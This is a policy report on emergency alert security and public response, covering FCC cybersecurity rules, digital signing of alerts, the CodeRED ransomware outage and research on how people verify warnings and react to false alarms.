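The final rule (FCC, 2026) requires stations to replace default passwords before using the equipment. New passwords must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used elsewhere. A station may instead use another login method, such as one-time codes, if it is secure enough. Stations must also install security updates promptly, allowing time for testing, and put the equipment behind a firewall or on a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage it remotely. The FCC published the rule on 31 July 2026,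 and it took effect on 29 September.

These are basic precautions, but the FCC had good evidence that many stations were not taking them. A trade group conceded that many stations had never changed the default password. REC Networks, which speaks for small broadcasters, had found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the login page of one common make of alert equipment. The FCC had urged stations in 2020, 2022 and 2025 to fix such problems, but successful attacks continued into 2026.

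Small stations objected that they had little money and few technical staff. The FCC refused to exempt them, partly because poor security makes them attractive targets and partly because a false alert from one station can spread through the relay. It estimated the cost at no more than $26 million a year, or about $1,000 for each EAS participant, based on ten hours of work each. Costs may vary widely around that average, since changing a password takes minutes but a volunteer-run station may have to hire someone to set up a firewall. The Colorado Broadcasters Association's *Complying with New FCC EAS Cybersecurity Rules* (2026), a notice for a training session, described the safeguards as potentially complex and costly for some stations.

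The FCC's estimate of the benefits is much weaker. The agency calculated that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009% of the American economy. Almost any measure costing $26 million would pass that test, and the calculation does not estimate how many attacks the rules will prevent. The repeated break-ins through weak passwords and exposed equipment are a better argument for the rules.

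### The proposals that the FCC dropped

The same order ended a broader set of proposals from 2022, which would have required broadcasters and carriers to report break-ins, write cybersecurity plans and certify those plans every year. Carriers would also have had to take steps to ensure that phones displayed only valid alerts.

Cost was the main objection to the plans. In 2022 the FCC had estimated that each participant would need ten hours a year to write, update and certify a plan. National Public Radio replied that this was at least ten times too low, and another group put the cost of an initial assessment at $10,000. The FCC accepted that it had counted the work of writing a plan but not of carrying it out. It kept three of the six basic measures that the plans would have contained and dropped a second login step, the replacement of equipment that manufacturers no longer support, and the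 erasure of user information from old devices before disposal.

The FCC decided to wait for a separate federal rule on reporting cyberattacks before acting on break-ins, so as not to require two reports of the same incident. No commenter had supported a new rule on forged phone alerts. AT&T and the wireless industry's trade association wanted to leave that matter to the international body that sets mobile standards. That body had published a study of possible solutions in 2023 but had not updated it since, and the FCC encouraged it to continue its work.

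Avoiding duplicate reports is reasonable, but in the same order the FCC both declined to require carriers to report attacks on phone alerts and relied on the absence of reported attacks.

### The proposal to authenticate every broadcast alert

The FCC described its next step as authenticating all EAS alerts before stations transmit them, but its draft rule covers only internet alerts, meaning those in the CAP format. Stations would have to reject any that lacked a valid signature. For the older relay, the FCC only asked whether signatures were feasible and how they might work.

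Requiring signatures on alerts sent over the internet looks easy to justify. Station equipment already has to check signatures when they are present, and most authorities that send alerts to broadcasters probably use IPAWS, which requires signatures. The FCC expects the software work and some other changes to have a one-time cost of no more than $13 million, and would give stations a year to comply. The main risk is that equipment will reject a real alert. In the 2023 nationwide test, 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. This is reassuring, although it was a single test announced in advance, and every participant was checking the same well-maintained signature. A state system that has never signed its alerts might have more trouble at first.

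Signatures are harder to add to the relay between stations, which sends data slowly, as sound. An expert group that advised the FCC in 2018 calculated that a 2,048-bit signature, sent twice for reliability, would add 8.6 seconds to the time needed to process an alert. Each station that passed on the alert might have to sign it again, so four relays in a row could add about 34 seconds. That delay matters little for a river flood but could matter for a tornado already on the ground. The added data might also confuse weather radios in homes and workplaces, which switch on automatically when they detect the existing codes.

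Managing the keys is the more serious obstacle. Any station that might pass on an alert could need its own key, and the stations that monitor it would need its current certificate. Certificates usually last a year, and equipment fetches new ones over the internet, but the relay is supposed to work without the internet. If a storm cut a station off for five days, any given certificate would have roughly a 1.4% chance of coming up for renewal in that time, and the station might then reject real alerts from that source. Issuing each new certificate a month before the old one expired would solve most of that problem. The FCC has also asked whether to let only a few organisations in each state sign relay alerts, which would reduce the number of keys but also the number of places where an alert could start.

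The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), the published version of the proposals, set deadlines of 31 August for comments and 29 September for replies. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's main trade group, supported digital signatures for alerts, according to Radio Ink's *NAB Rebuffs FCC's Proposed 72-Hour EAS Fix Deadline*. Digital Alert Systems (2026), which makes alert equipment, had earlier asked for signatures on every internet alert. In its new comments, it recommended building on CAP and certified equipment and opposed new or incompatible demands on the relay. The difficulties with the relay are real, although the company has an interest in the answer because it sells certified equipment.

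Signing the internet alerts and leaving the relay unchanged for now would close the odd gap in the rules at little cost. But the relay would remain open to forgery, and its safety would still depend on passwords, updates and firewalls at thousands of stations.

### CodeRED and the loss of a shared platform

A signature is useful only while the right people control the key. When someone has stolen a key, or might have, the remedy is revocation, which means telling every receiver to stop accepting the key, even from its legitimate owner.

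In November 2025 ransomware hit CodeRED, a commercial platform that many American local governments used to call, text and email residents who had signed up. Agencies that reached IPAWS through CodeRED also lost that connection, which was their usual way of sending alerts to every phone in an area. Crisis24, the company that ran CodeRED, abandoned the old platform and rebuilt the service elsewhere.

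Suspending a compromised platform is easy to defend, because an intruder in a shared system may be able to use many agencies' credentials at once, and the company may need days to work out what the intruder reached. But the agencies that lose access have done nothing wrong, and their areas still face the same risk of floods and landslides. Suppose a platform serves 500 counties and each sends one life-saving alert every 100 days on average. That is five alerts a day, so during a two-day suspension about ten would have to go out another way or not at all.

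Agencies used their remaining channels, including official websites, social media and door-to-door visits. None of these fully replaces a phone alert, which can wake people up, while a social media post reaches only those who are awake and looking. A deputy at the door is hard to mistake for a forgery, but at two minutes a house one deputy reaches only 30 homes in an hour, and the homeowners in Hurricane, Utah, had just minutes. A county could also ask the state or a neighbouring authority with working access to IPAWS to send an alert for it, which works best if they have agreed in advance who will call whom and who will write the text.

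Crisis24 restored residents' details from a backup dated 31 March 2025, so people who had signed up since then could be missing from the new system. They might believe they were still on the list and take the lack of alerts to mean there was no danger. Cell broadcast avoids this problem because it doesn't use a subscriber list.

### Blocking a sender without silencing a community

The choice is less stark if an authority has a second way into the gateway, through a different company's software and with different credentials. FEMA could then block the suspect route and leave the other open. A second login to the same platform would not help. The backup also needs regular tests, because staff are unlikely to manage it well if they first use it during a flood.

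Where there is no second route, FEMA could confirm an official's identity by calling a number already on file and issue a new certificate for clean software. It could also let the state send the county's alerts in the meantime, much as Brazil's national disaster centre sent alerts for the states after the June 2026 intrusion. Either arrangement would delay a real warning by minutes or hours, but the warning could still be sent.

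Revocation is fairly simple when one gateway checks the signatures, because FEMA can withdraw an authority's access in one place. If thousands of stations checked one another's signatures, every station that relied on a stolen key would have to be told about the theft. Early renewal doesn't help, since nobody knows in advance when a key will be stolen. A station without internet access would have to choose between accepting alerts signed with a key that might be stolen and rejecting alerts that were probably real. Accepting them is usually the better risk during a disaster that has taken down the internet, and an attacker could exploit that.

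The key that IPAWS uses to sign alerts for broadcasters would be the hardest to revoke. Under the proposed rule, stations that stopped trusting it would reject every IPAWS alert until they received a new certificate. The relay would still work because it doesn't use the key, which is one reason the FCC declined to phase it out. Although relayed alerts are easier to forge, having the relay would make it safer to shut down the signed path if someone stole the key.

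## How people check a warning before they act

Phones display a warning without checking where it came from, so any checking after it arrives is up to the recipient. Many people look out of the window, turn on the television, ring a relative or watch what the neighbours are doing. Disaster researchers call this milling, meaning the time people spend seeking confirmation and talking to others before acting on a warning. Emergency managers want less of it because it delays people who should be leaving, but it is also the only way most recipients can test a warning.

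### From the alert to the action

Much of the research on public warnings builds on a 1990 review by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, diagrams their account in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025). In that account, people receive a message, understand it, believe it, personalise it (conclude that it applies to them) and decide what to do, looking for confirmation along the way. They start out assuming they are safe, which is correct on almost any day, and the message has to overcome that assumption.

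Each step can fail while the others succeed. A family in Mount Vernon could have understood the order to leave, believed that the river was rising and still stayed home because they trusted the flood wall. Better security can, at most, help people believe a warning, since a valid signature would not show them that their own street is in the floodplain.

The message has a smaller role in Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's Protective Action Decision Model, which they revised in 2012. In the model, people also notice environmental cues, such as smoke or rising water, and social cues, such as a neighbour loading a car. They weigh these cues and the message alongside what they think of the sender. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to do it now. When they can't decide, they ask what else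 they need to know, where they could find it and whether they can safely wait for it.

On this account, some hazards are much easier to check than others. People can see a wildfire's smoke but not a missile in flight or a flood crest still 20 miles upstream, and a clear sky makes them doubt a warning even if it is true.

### Milling as an untrained security check

Milling makes sense because if a missile is really coming, other people should know about it, so someone who gets an alert and finds nothing on the news has some reason to doubt it. Milling can also catch a forged alert that reaches only one phone or neighbourhood.

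Independent confirmation of a warning has to come from a source that does not share the original source's data, software, credentials or operators. Few people know which sources those are, and someone looking at a screen usually has no way to tell. In Hawaii in 2018, television carried the same false alert as phones because one click had sent it to both. A hotel guest who saw other guests running learned only that they had read the alert too.

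Hawaii's sirens came closer to being a separate source. The state had begun monthly tests of its attack warning a few months earlier, so people expected to hear sirens in a real attack. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2018) spoke to a man who had gone downstairs, seen everyone panicking and started laughing, because no sirens had gone off. He was right, and so were many others who reasoned the same way. But sirens did sound in some communities, where the same check would have confirmed a missile that did not exist. And if a real missile had come while the sirens were broken, the man would not have taken shelter.

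### What people did during the Hawaii alert

Several groups of researchers studied what people in Hawaii did in the 38 minutes before the correction, but none had a representative sample. In *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, a conference paper that had not been peer reviewed, Gissing and Avci (2018) sorted what 207 recipients had told reporters into overlapping categories, so one person can appear in several rows.

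| What people described | Number | Share of 207 |
|---|---|---|
| Took some protective action | 136 | 66% |
| Apparently did not try to confirm the alert | 64 | 31% |
| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 | 21% |
| Checked social media | 26 | 13% |
| Searched websites | 16 | 8% |
| Listened for sirens | 16 | 8% |
| Contacted other people to check | 15 | 7% |
| Watched television | 11 | 5% |
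| Rang the authorities | 3 | 1% |
| Took no action | 16 | 8% |

The 66% figure overstates how many people obeyed the warning, because Gissing and Avci counted texting a relative and packing a bag as protective actions. Forty-three people tried to shelter where they were, 15 left a building to shelter somewhere else, and 12 left an open space. Even if no one was counted twice, that makes 70 people, or about a third.

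*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey about the false missile alert in Hawaii. Most respondents did not seek shelter immediately but spent time looking for more information, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. A majority looked on social media or checked with family and friends, as Harlow reported in *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*. The recruitment method probably accounts for some of that result, since DeYoung and colleagues found volunteers through social media and email, and people who answer a survey they found on social media are likelier than most to look there in an emergency. Reporters, in turn, favour people with a dramatic story. Because the survey and the news reports are biased in different ways, it is reasonably safe to conclude that many people checked before sheltering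 or instead of sheltering. Nobody has a good estimate of the share in the whole state.

For *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (2019), Murthy, Krishna and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention searched for that morning's tweets containing words such as "ballistic", "shelter" and "alarm". They found 127,125, or 14,530 without retweets and quote tweets. People posted 5,880 of these before the correction and 8,650 in the 38 minutes after it. The researchers identified four themes in the earlier tweets: taking in the news, passing it on, expressing fear, and "authentication", which meant any attempt to validate the alert. Examples of authentication included "Is this missile threat real?" and a tweet asking where the news coverage was. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only after the correction.

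The study is good evidence that people tried to authenticate the alert in public, but not of how many did, because Murthy and colleagues did not report how many tweets fell under each theme, and people outside Hawaii could have written some of them. One person, whose tweet the researchers filed under sharing, tagged Pacific Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the White House. Pacific Command could have confirmed whether the alert was real, but a tweet was a poor way to reach it.

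Some people were searching for what to do, not just for whether the alert was real. Jennifer Trivedi, a University of Delaware researcher, began interviewing people in Hawaii two days after the alert. In UDaily's *False-alarm lessons*, she said confusion was the most common reaction during the alert and almost nobody used the word "panic". People did not know where to shelter or whether to fetch their children from school. The Associated Press (2018) reported that more people than she had expected had also looked elsewhere to confirm the alert. People who doubt an alert need a second source, while those who believe it but do not know what to do need a better first message.

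Gissing and Avci give a missile's flight time as 12 to 15 minutes, so a real missile would have hit between 8:19 and 8:22. The state agency posted its first public denial at 8:20. Anyone who waited for an official answer before taking cover would have waited about as long as a real missile takes to arrive.

Sixteen people told reporters that they had done nothing. Seven thought nothing could be done, four noticed that the sirens were silent, two expected the missile to miss or the military to shoot it down, and two took the alert for a joke or a hoax. Only six of the sixteen gave a reason that involved doubting the alert. Another 36 people said they had trusted it because of the tension between the United States and North Korea. They were quickly checking the alert against what they already knew, and this led them to believe a false alert.

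### Who leaves, and on whose word

People facing a hurricane usually have days to act and a road inland, while people in Hawaii had minutes and nowhere obvious to go. Researchers have also studied hurricane evacuation decisions for much longer. In 2016 Shih-Kai Huang, Michael Lindell and Carla Prater pooled 49 studies of these decisions, 38 about real storms and 11 about hypothetical ones. Households were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw the weather get worse, saw other people go, or expected serious harm. Demographic differences between households mattered less.

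The weight people give to official warnings helps them act on real ones but also makes them more likely to follow false ones. The other items on the list offer some protection against a false order. If a forged hurricane evacuation order went out on a calm day, for example, the weather would not support it. These checks offer less protection once the first few families believe the order and start loading their cars, because their neighbours will see them leaving and may take that as confirmation.

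In *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, researchers showed focus groups simulated cell broadcast flood warnings and asked how they would react. Four responses made up 92% of the actions participants named. One was preparing to leave, and the other three were ways of checking the warning: judging whether it was genuine and how serious the risk was, contacting people, and clicking the link. Among participants who had lived through a flood, 87% said they would prepare to leave, compared with 35% of all participants.

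These were small groups discussing an imaginary flood. Huang and colleagues found that studies of hypothetical hurricanes gave similar results to studies of real ones for 10 of the 17 factors they compared. Answers like these are therefore some guide to what influences people's decisions to leave, but a poor guide to how many would leave.

People often act on warnings that reach them through someone other than the alerting authority. In Gissing and Avci's sample, 89 people had received the state's message directly and 17 had heard about it from someone else, such as a relative. Hotels passed it on to guests. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a review of earlier studies, includes two cases in which the authorities themselves depended on someone else. Officials in Mauritius learned of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami from the international news, when its effects were already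 visible, and the weather service then rang hotels directly. During a cyclone on India's east coast in 2003, the technical warning did not include advice on whether to evacuate, and district administrators made that decision.

Intermediaries such as hotel managers can stop a bad warning if they check it themselves. If they only pass it on, they make it more convincing, because a guest who hears it from the manager will reasonably assume that the manager has good reason to believe it.

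### Wording that shortens the search

Warning researchers broadly agree that a message should say who sent it, what the hazard is, what it can do, where it is, when it will arrive, and what people should do. They reason that people will go looking for whatever the message leaves out.

The most direct support comes from Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*. They gave people messages with varying amounts of information and asked what they understood, what they believed and what they would do next. People who read longer messages were less inclined to look for more information and to confirm what they had read. Wood and colleagues concluded that longer messages would shorten the delay before people act, though they measured intentions, not the behaviour of people in danger.

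Later evidence that an alert's wording affects how much people check it is weaker. Sutton and her colleagues assigned 973 people in New York City to one of five hazards, including a blackout, a chemical release and a police incident, and to one of three versions of the alert. Two versions followed agencies' usual practice, one complete and one incomplete. The third used standard wording that the researchers had designed. People who read the third version understood the alert best, believed most strongly that something serious was happening, and were most confident that they could protect themselves. The version made no difference to how much people wanted to look for information about what had happened or what to do. In a repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities, the researchers' messages again did better than the usual ones.

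Length may be one reason for the difference. In the police example, all three versions were well over 90 characters long, so even the incomplete one gave people a fair amount of information. The versions also differed in more than completeness. The incomplete one told people to stay inside and lock their doors because of an incident "in your area", while the others told them to avoid a particular street, so it is hard to say which change produced which effect.

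Milling may depend less on the message than the standard account assumes. In *A Walk in the Park*, an experiment with weather warnings in a virtual city, receiving a warning did not affect people's intention to look for more information. Anxious people intended to look for more, and the researchers took this as contradicting the idea of milling. A simulated storm puts nobody in danger, so the result may not apply to a real one. But if people search because they are frightened, better wording will reduce the searching only as far as it calms them.

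The experiments give good evidence that complete messages help people understand and believe a warning, but only mixed evidence that such messages stop people from checking it.

*Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton's December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that only 8.5% of the WEA messages sent to American phones from 2012 to 2022 had all five elements. Including all five was difficult for much of that period because alerts were limited to 90 characters. The Hawaii missile alert used 88 characters and left out who had sent it and when the missile would arrive. Authorities now have 360 characters, but Sutton said that many still write 90-character messages and that this length delays action.

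Jargon is another problem. Some places use numbered levels, others "Ready, Set, Go", and others "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order". In a study by Sutton's group, a significant portion of respondents could not tell whether the warning or the order meant they should leave now. Skagit County's "Level Three - Go" at least put a plain word beside the number. People who don't know what an order means have to ask, and an observer can't tell from this whether they are confused by the order or doubt it.

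Sutton blamed the rules for much of this. To get access to IPAWS, a jurisdiction needs only one person to complete a two-hour online course and one to show they can send a message. The monthly proficiency test checks the software, and a message reading "Test, Test, Test" will pass. She asked Congress for national standards, training for everyone with access, and software that prompts officials for each of the five elements. She runs a business that trains agencies to write alerts, so she could benefit financially from the training proposal. The prompts would cost little and make sense whoever does the training.

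### What a forger can copy

A forger can easily reproduce everything that makes a warning persuasive, naming the county, the river, the street, the time and the right thing to do in plain words. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2024) provides ready-made statements covering 48 hazards and 112 protective actions, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. These statements help officials who have to write an alert in the middle of the night, but forgers can use them too.

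Good wording is very little evidence of where a message came from. If it also reduces milling (the checking people do before they act on a warning), it gives recipients less time to notice a fake.

The risk of forgery is still a bad reason to write vaguer warnings. A forger can send a complete message whatever the county does, so vague official alerts would slow the response to real floods and make the forgery look more professional than the real alert. Detail also gives people something to check. Somebody who lives by the river can see whether it has reached the road named in an alert, but a threat "in your area" is too vague to check this way. A specific forgery is more persuasive at first but easier to expose afterwards, at least when people nearby can see the hazard.

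Clicking a link in the alert is riskier, because if the alert is forged, the forger chooses where the link leads. Clicking the link was one of the four common responses in the flood study. A website or radio station that people already know is a safer way to check. Many people will now ask a chatbot, but its answer may be based on the same alert.

### The test of 17 November 2026

During the nationwide EAS test in November 2026, some people made the opposite mistake. The message was authentic, authorised and true, since it said only that this was a test, but they took it as a sign that the government was hiding something.

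FEMA and the FCC had announced the test in September. James (2026), in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test*, reported that it would run for about a minute on radio and television at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time, and that phones would not receive an alert and no one would need to do anything. Federal rules require such a test at least once every three years.

Several other systems then failed. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) lists a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November, a nationwide halt to flights on the 13th, trouble at several large banks on the 16th, and faults at Apple and on the National Security Agency's internal network on the day of the test. Officials attributed them to separate technical problems. The aviation regulator, for instance, blamed a contractor who was upgrading a router in Arkansas.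 People on TikTok connected the outages to the test and warned of a 90-day blackout starting on 17 November. Some cited a real Defense Department programme to let military bases run for at least 90 days without the civilian power grid.

One account went further and posted a video in which President Trump appeared to announce a 90-day blackout "before the end of the year". Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, traced the footage to a news conference on 9 November at which Trump had announced no blackout. The account was using the clip to promote cryptocurrency. The clip's maker gave it a well-known source, a hazard and a rough time, and released it in a week when people could see real systems failing.

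Spanish-language rumours about the FEMA test cited events abroad as proof of coming blackouts. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed more than 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles from the week leading up to the test, with over 95 million views in total, according to ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026). The claims spread most widely when mainstream and clickbait outlets ran alarming headlines over articles that often debunked them. Rafael Olavarría, a consultant to the institute, thought the rumours spread because they were "anchored in things that are real".

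People who believed the rumour were milling, in a sense. They were puzzled by a message, looked for other signs and found plenty, but they mistakenly counted the test as one of them. The date was fixed in September, so the test was going to take place whether or not there was an emergency. Someone who put the chance of a hidden emergency at 1 in 1,000 before thinking about the test should therefore have kept it at 1 in 1,000 afterwards. The outages were reasonable grounds for some extra suspicion until they were explained, because a cyberattack would make several failures in one week more likely.

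Checking the origin of the message would not have helped, because believers already accepted that it came from the government. A denial from the same government was not much use either. FEMA posted that there were "No blackouts, no secret emergencies" (Bressner, 2026, *Stay calm — the government is just testing the emergency alert system today*), but an agency hiding an emergency would post the same thing. The September announcement was better evidence, since anyone could confirm that it was older than the outages, though a determined believer could reply that the government had planned the blackout in September as well. The predictions that named 17 November failed when the day passed, but the fake video's deadline was "before the end of the year", so its prediction could not be disproved for another six weeks.

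The figure of 95 million views can overstate how many people were taken in, because it includes everyone who clicked on an alarming headline and then read the debunking underneath it. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating viral posts as evidence of a wider change in belief, because most such theories die out as news coverage shifts to other topics.

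## What false alarms and corrections do to later compliance

Officials often worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which the more false alarms people receive, the less likely they are to protect themselves at the next warning. A survey showing that false alarms irritate people does not establish this effect, because irritated people may still take shelter. Evidence that people do more milling (checking a warning before acting on it) after a false alarm does not establish it either, unless the checking makes them act too late or not at all.

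Researchers distinguish the actual false alarm ratio, calculated from forecasters' records, from the perceived ratio, which is what people believe it to be. If false alarms reduce compliance by lowering people's opinion of the system, the perceived ratio should rise with the actual one, and people who perceive more false alarms should respond less to warnings. Most of the research concerns American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, and it supports neither expectation well.

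### Near misses and alarms with no basis

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Each event was in a different county, and the interviews took place within about a month of it. When the researchers asked what a false alarm was, people disagreed:

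| What people took "false alarm" to mean | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning issued without good reason | 35.2% |
| No clear answer | 8.5% |
| A test or a malfunction | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no reason given | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, even if a funnel cloud formed but never reached the ground. This report treats a warning about such a funnel cloud as true, because the danger was a real possibility. By contrast, the Hawaii missile alert and Brazil's alien attack alert had no basis.

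Tornado statistics are therefore better evidence about honest forecasting under uncertainty than about how people respond to warnings after a system is compromised. In Trainor and colleagues' data, the closest thing to evidence on compromise comes from the small group who thought of a false alarm as a test or a malfunction. They were slightly more likely to have done nothing at the latest warning, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between people.

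Nobody tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false, or why. This may be partly why people greatly underestimate how common false alarms are. When asked to rate their frequency on a scale from 1 to 10, 64.8% of respondents answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false alarms in most of the areas surveyed.

### Evidence that false alarms do harm

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (roughly the typical distance between an area's ratio and the average) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

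They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Improving both would require better forecasts.

Casualties measure compliance only indirectly, since people can shelter and still die. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. Their results imply that when a county's actual false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Among people who either sheltered or did nothing, if half sheltered in one county, about 38% would shelter in a county whose ratio was ten points higher. The ratio people perceived made no significant difference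 to what they did.

This result is less secure than it might seem from the 804 interviews, because everyone in a county has the same actual ratio and the study therefore compares only 17 ratios. Any other difference between the counties could produce the pattern. In Tulsa and Denver, the latest warning was itself a false alarm, which would have raised the county's ratio and also gave people fewer signs of danger to act on. The ratio could therefore look like a cause of inaction when both were partly results of the same storm.

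After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This fits the claim that false alarms make people less likely to comply with later warnings, but people explaining their own behaviour after a disaster may not know what caused it.

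### Evidence that the fear is exaggerated

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states and reached a different conclusion. On average, respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39%, while the actual ratio for their counties averaged about 87%. The correlation between estimated and actual ratios was almost exactly zero. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning.

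The perceived false alarm ratio did predict action, but in the opposite direction to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. People who put the ratio ten percentage points higher had about 8% higher odds of having acted. Distrust probably doesn't explain this, since people who rated alerts as more accurate were also more likely to act. A better explanation is probably that people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also shelter more often. People who have sheltered unnecessarily are also likely to remember it.

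Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect them. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 55% that they would look for more information before deciding, and 44% that they would be more critical. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. These answers are people's predictions about themselves, and one person could agree with all three statements about future warnings.

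The researchers advised forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. That may well be right, because a missed tornado can kill people who had no chance to shelter. But the advice goes further than the surveys can support, because they covered one region and relied on respondents' memories.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

The difference is hard to attribute to chance. Within Lim and colleagues' published margins of error, the odds of acting fall by at most about 6% for each ten-point rise in the actual false alarm ratio, a third of the fall Trainor and colleagues estimated.

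One possible reason is that false alarms were so common in the Southeast that people would barely notice the differences between counties. About 30% of those surveyed lived in a county where every tornado warning over five years had been a false alarm. If people already discount warnings when 85% are false, a rise to 95% may change little.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and they paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high rates led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference.

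Very low false alarm rates also led to worse decisions. This makes sense because cautious advice has to produce false alarms when precautions are cheap and disasters expensive. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. On nights with a 20% chance, the right advice is to salt, even though there will be no ice four times out of five.

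Memory may also matter, because Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning from the previous few weeks, while Lim and colleagues asked about a tornado that could have been years earlier. Places with high false alarm ratios may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as having weak, brief tornadoes that forecasters struggle to detect.

On balance, years of frequent false alarms probably reduce sheltering somewhat in some places, even though people don't realise how many they have had. They may get used to hearing a siren and carrying on. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre, states more definitely that people gradually take less action on warnings of a hazard when many of those warnings prove false. The tornado evidence is more divided. It also concerns repeated false alarms, so it cannot show how one spectacular false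 alert affects a state or a city.

LeClerc and Joslyn also found that people complied more and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. A warning of a 30% chance of flooding isn't wrong just because the river doesn't flood, so people have less reason to distrust later warnings. This is a good reason to state probabilities in forecasts that people see in advance. But a stated probability doesn't protect against a compromised system, because an intruder can enter any number and a faulty model can calculate a wrong one.

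### Trust after an earthquake alert

Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and warn other phones before the shaking arrives. On 23 April 2025 it alerted more than 16 million users to a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, analysed the survey that came with the alert. Of the 67,056 people who reported when the alert arrived, 50.5% received it before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% afterwards.

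Among people who felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust the alerts less in future, which was more than chance would predict, and 1,022 said it made no difference. Of those who felt weak shaking, 545 said they would trust the alerts less, fewer than expected for such a large group. Feeling even a little movement apparently reassured people that the alert had been right.

People's future trust was much more strongly associated with the alert's timing than with the shaking they felt. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.21 for timing and 0.04 for shaking. People who lost trust were heavily concentrated among those alerted after the shaking. In that group, 1,237 people called the alert "not helpful at all", compared with 158 in the much larger group alerted beforehand.

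Late alerts were most common near the epicentre, where there was least time to send one. The people who lost trust may therefore include many of those at greatest risk in the next earthquake on the same fault.

A second study of the same earthquake, *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (Wang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to classify 511 posts on X. People tended to call late alerts inaccurate, even when the details were correct, and to trust the system less. The sample is small. The researchers also found that most posts the model had labelled as describing an alert after the shaking actually described an alert that never came, so the finding is partly about missing alerts.

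Google employees carried out much of this work, Google funded the survey analysis, and both studies relied on people who chose to respond or post. The large difference between late and unfelt alerts is still informative because it appears within one survey. But the people who felt nothing had been alerted to a real earthquake, which they could confirm on the news within minutes, so their mild reaction is evidence about near misses. A phone alert for an earthquake that never happened, caused by a technical failure of the automated system, might reduce trust more.

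If other hazards follow the same pattern, an intruder who delays or blocks a real warning could do more lasting damage to trust than one who sends a false alert.

### People who switch alerts off

People who switch off alerts after a false alarm will not see the next one, so they cannot reconsider as someone who only distrusts alerts can. If 1% of the nearly 10 million people in Los Angeles County had switched off local alerts after the mistaken wildfire alert, nearly 100,000 people would get no phone warning of the next fire.

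RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed more than 80,000 people within hours of the 2023 national test. Two of its researchers discussed the results in The Alerting Authority's podcast episode *Do Alerts Really Work?*. People who got their phones through subsidy programmes for low-income households reported opting out of alerts almost three times as often as others. Younger adults also opted out more, and Rachel Steratore, one of the researchers, suggested that they might be more comfortable changing their phone settings.

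She stressed that these were correlations, and that the survey could not separate the effects of too many alerts, alerts sent to too wide an area, irrelevant messages and lack of trust. Counting opt-outs before and after a known false alert, such as the ones in Los Angeles and Brazil, would give much better evidence. Phone makers or carriers would be better placed than survey researchers to do this, since people may not remember when they changed a setting.

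### How soon to correct, and what to say

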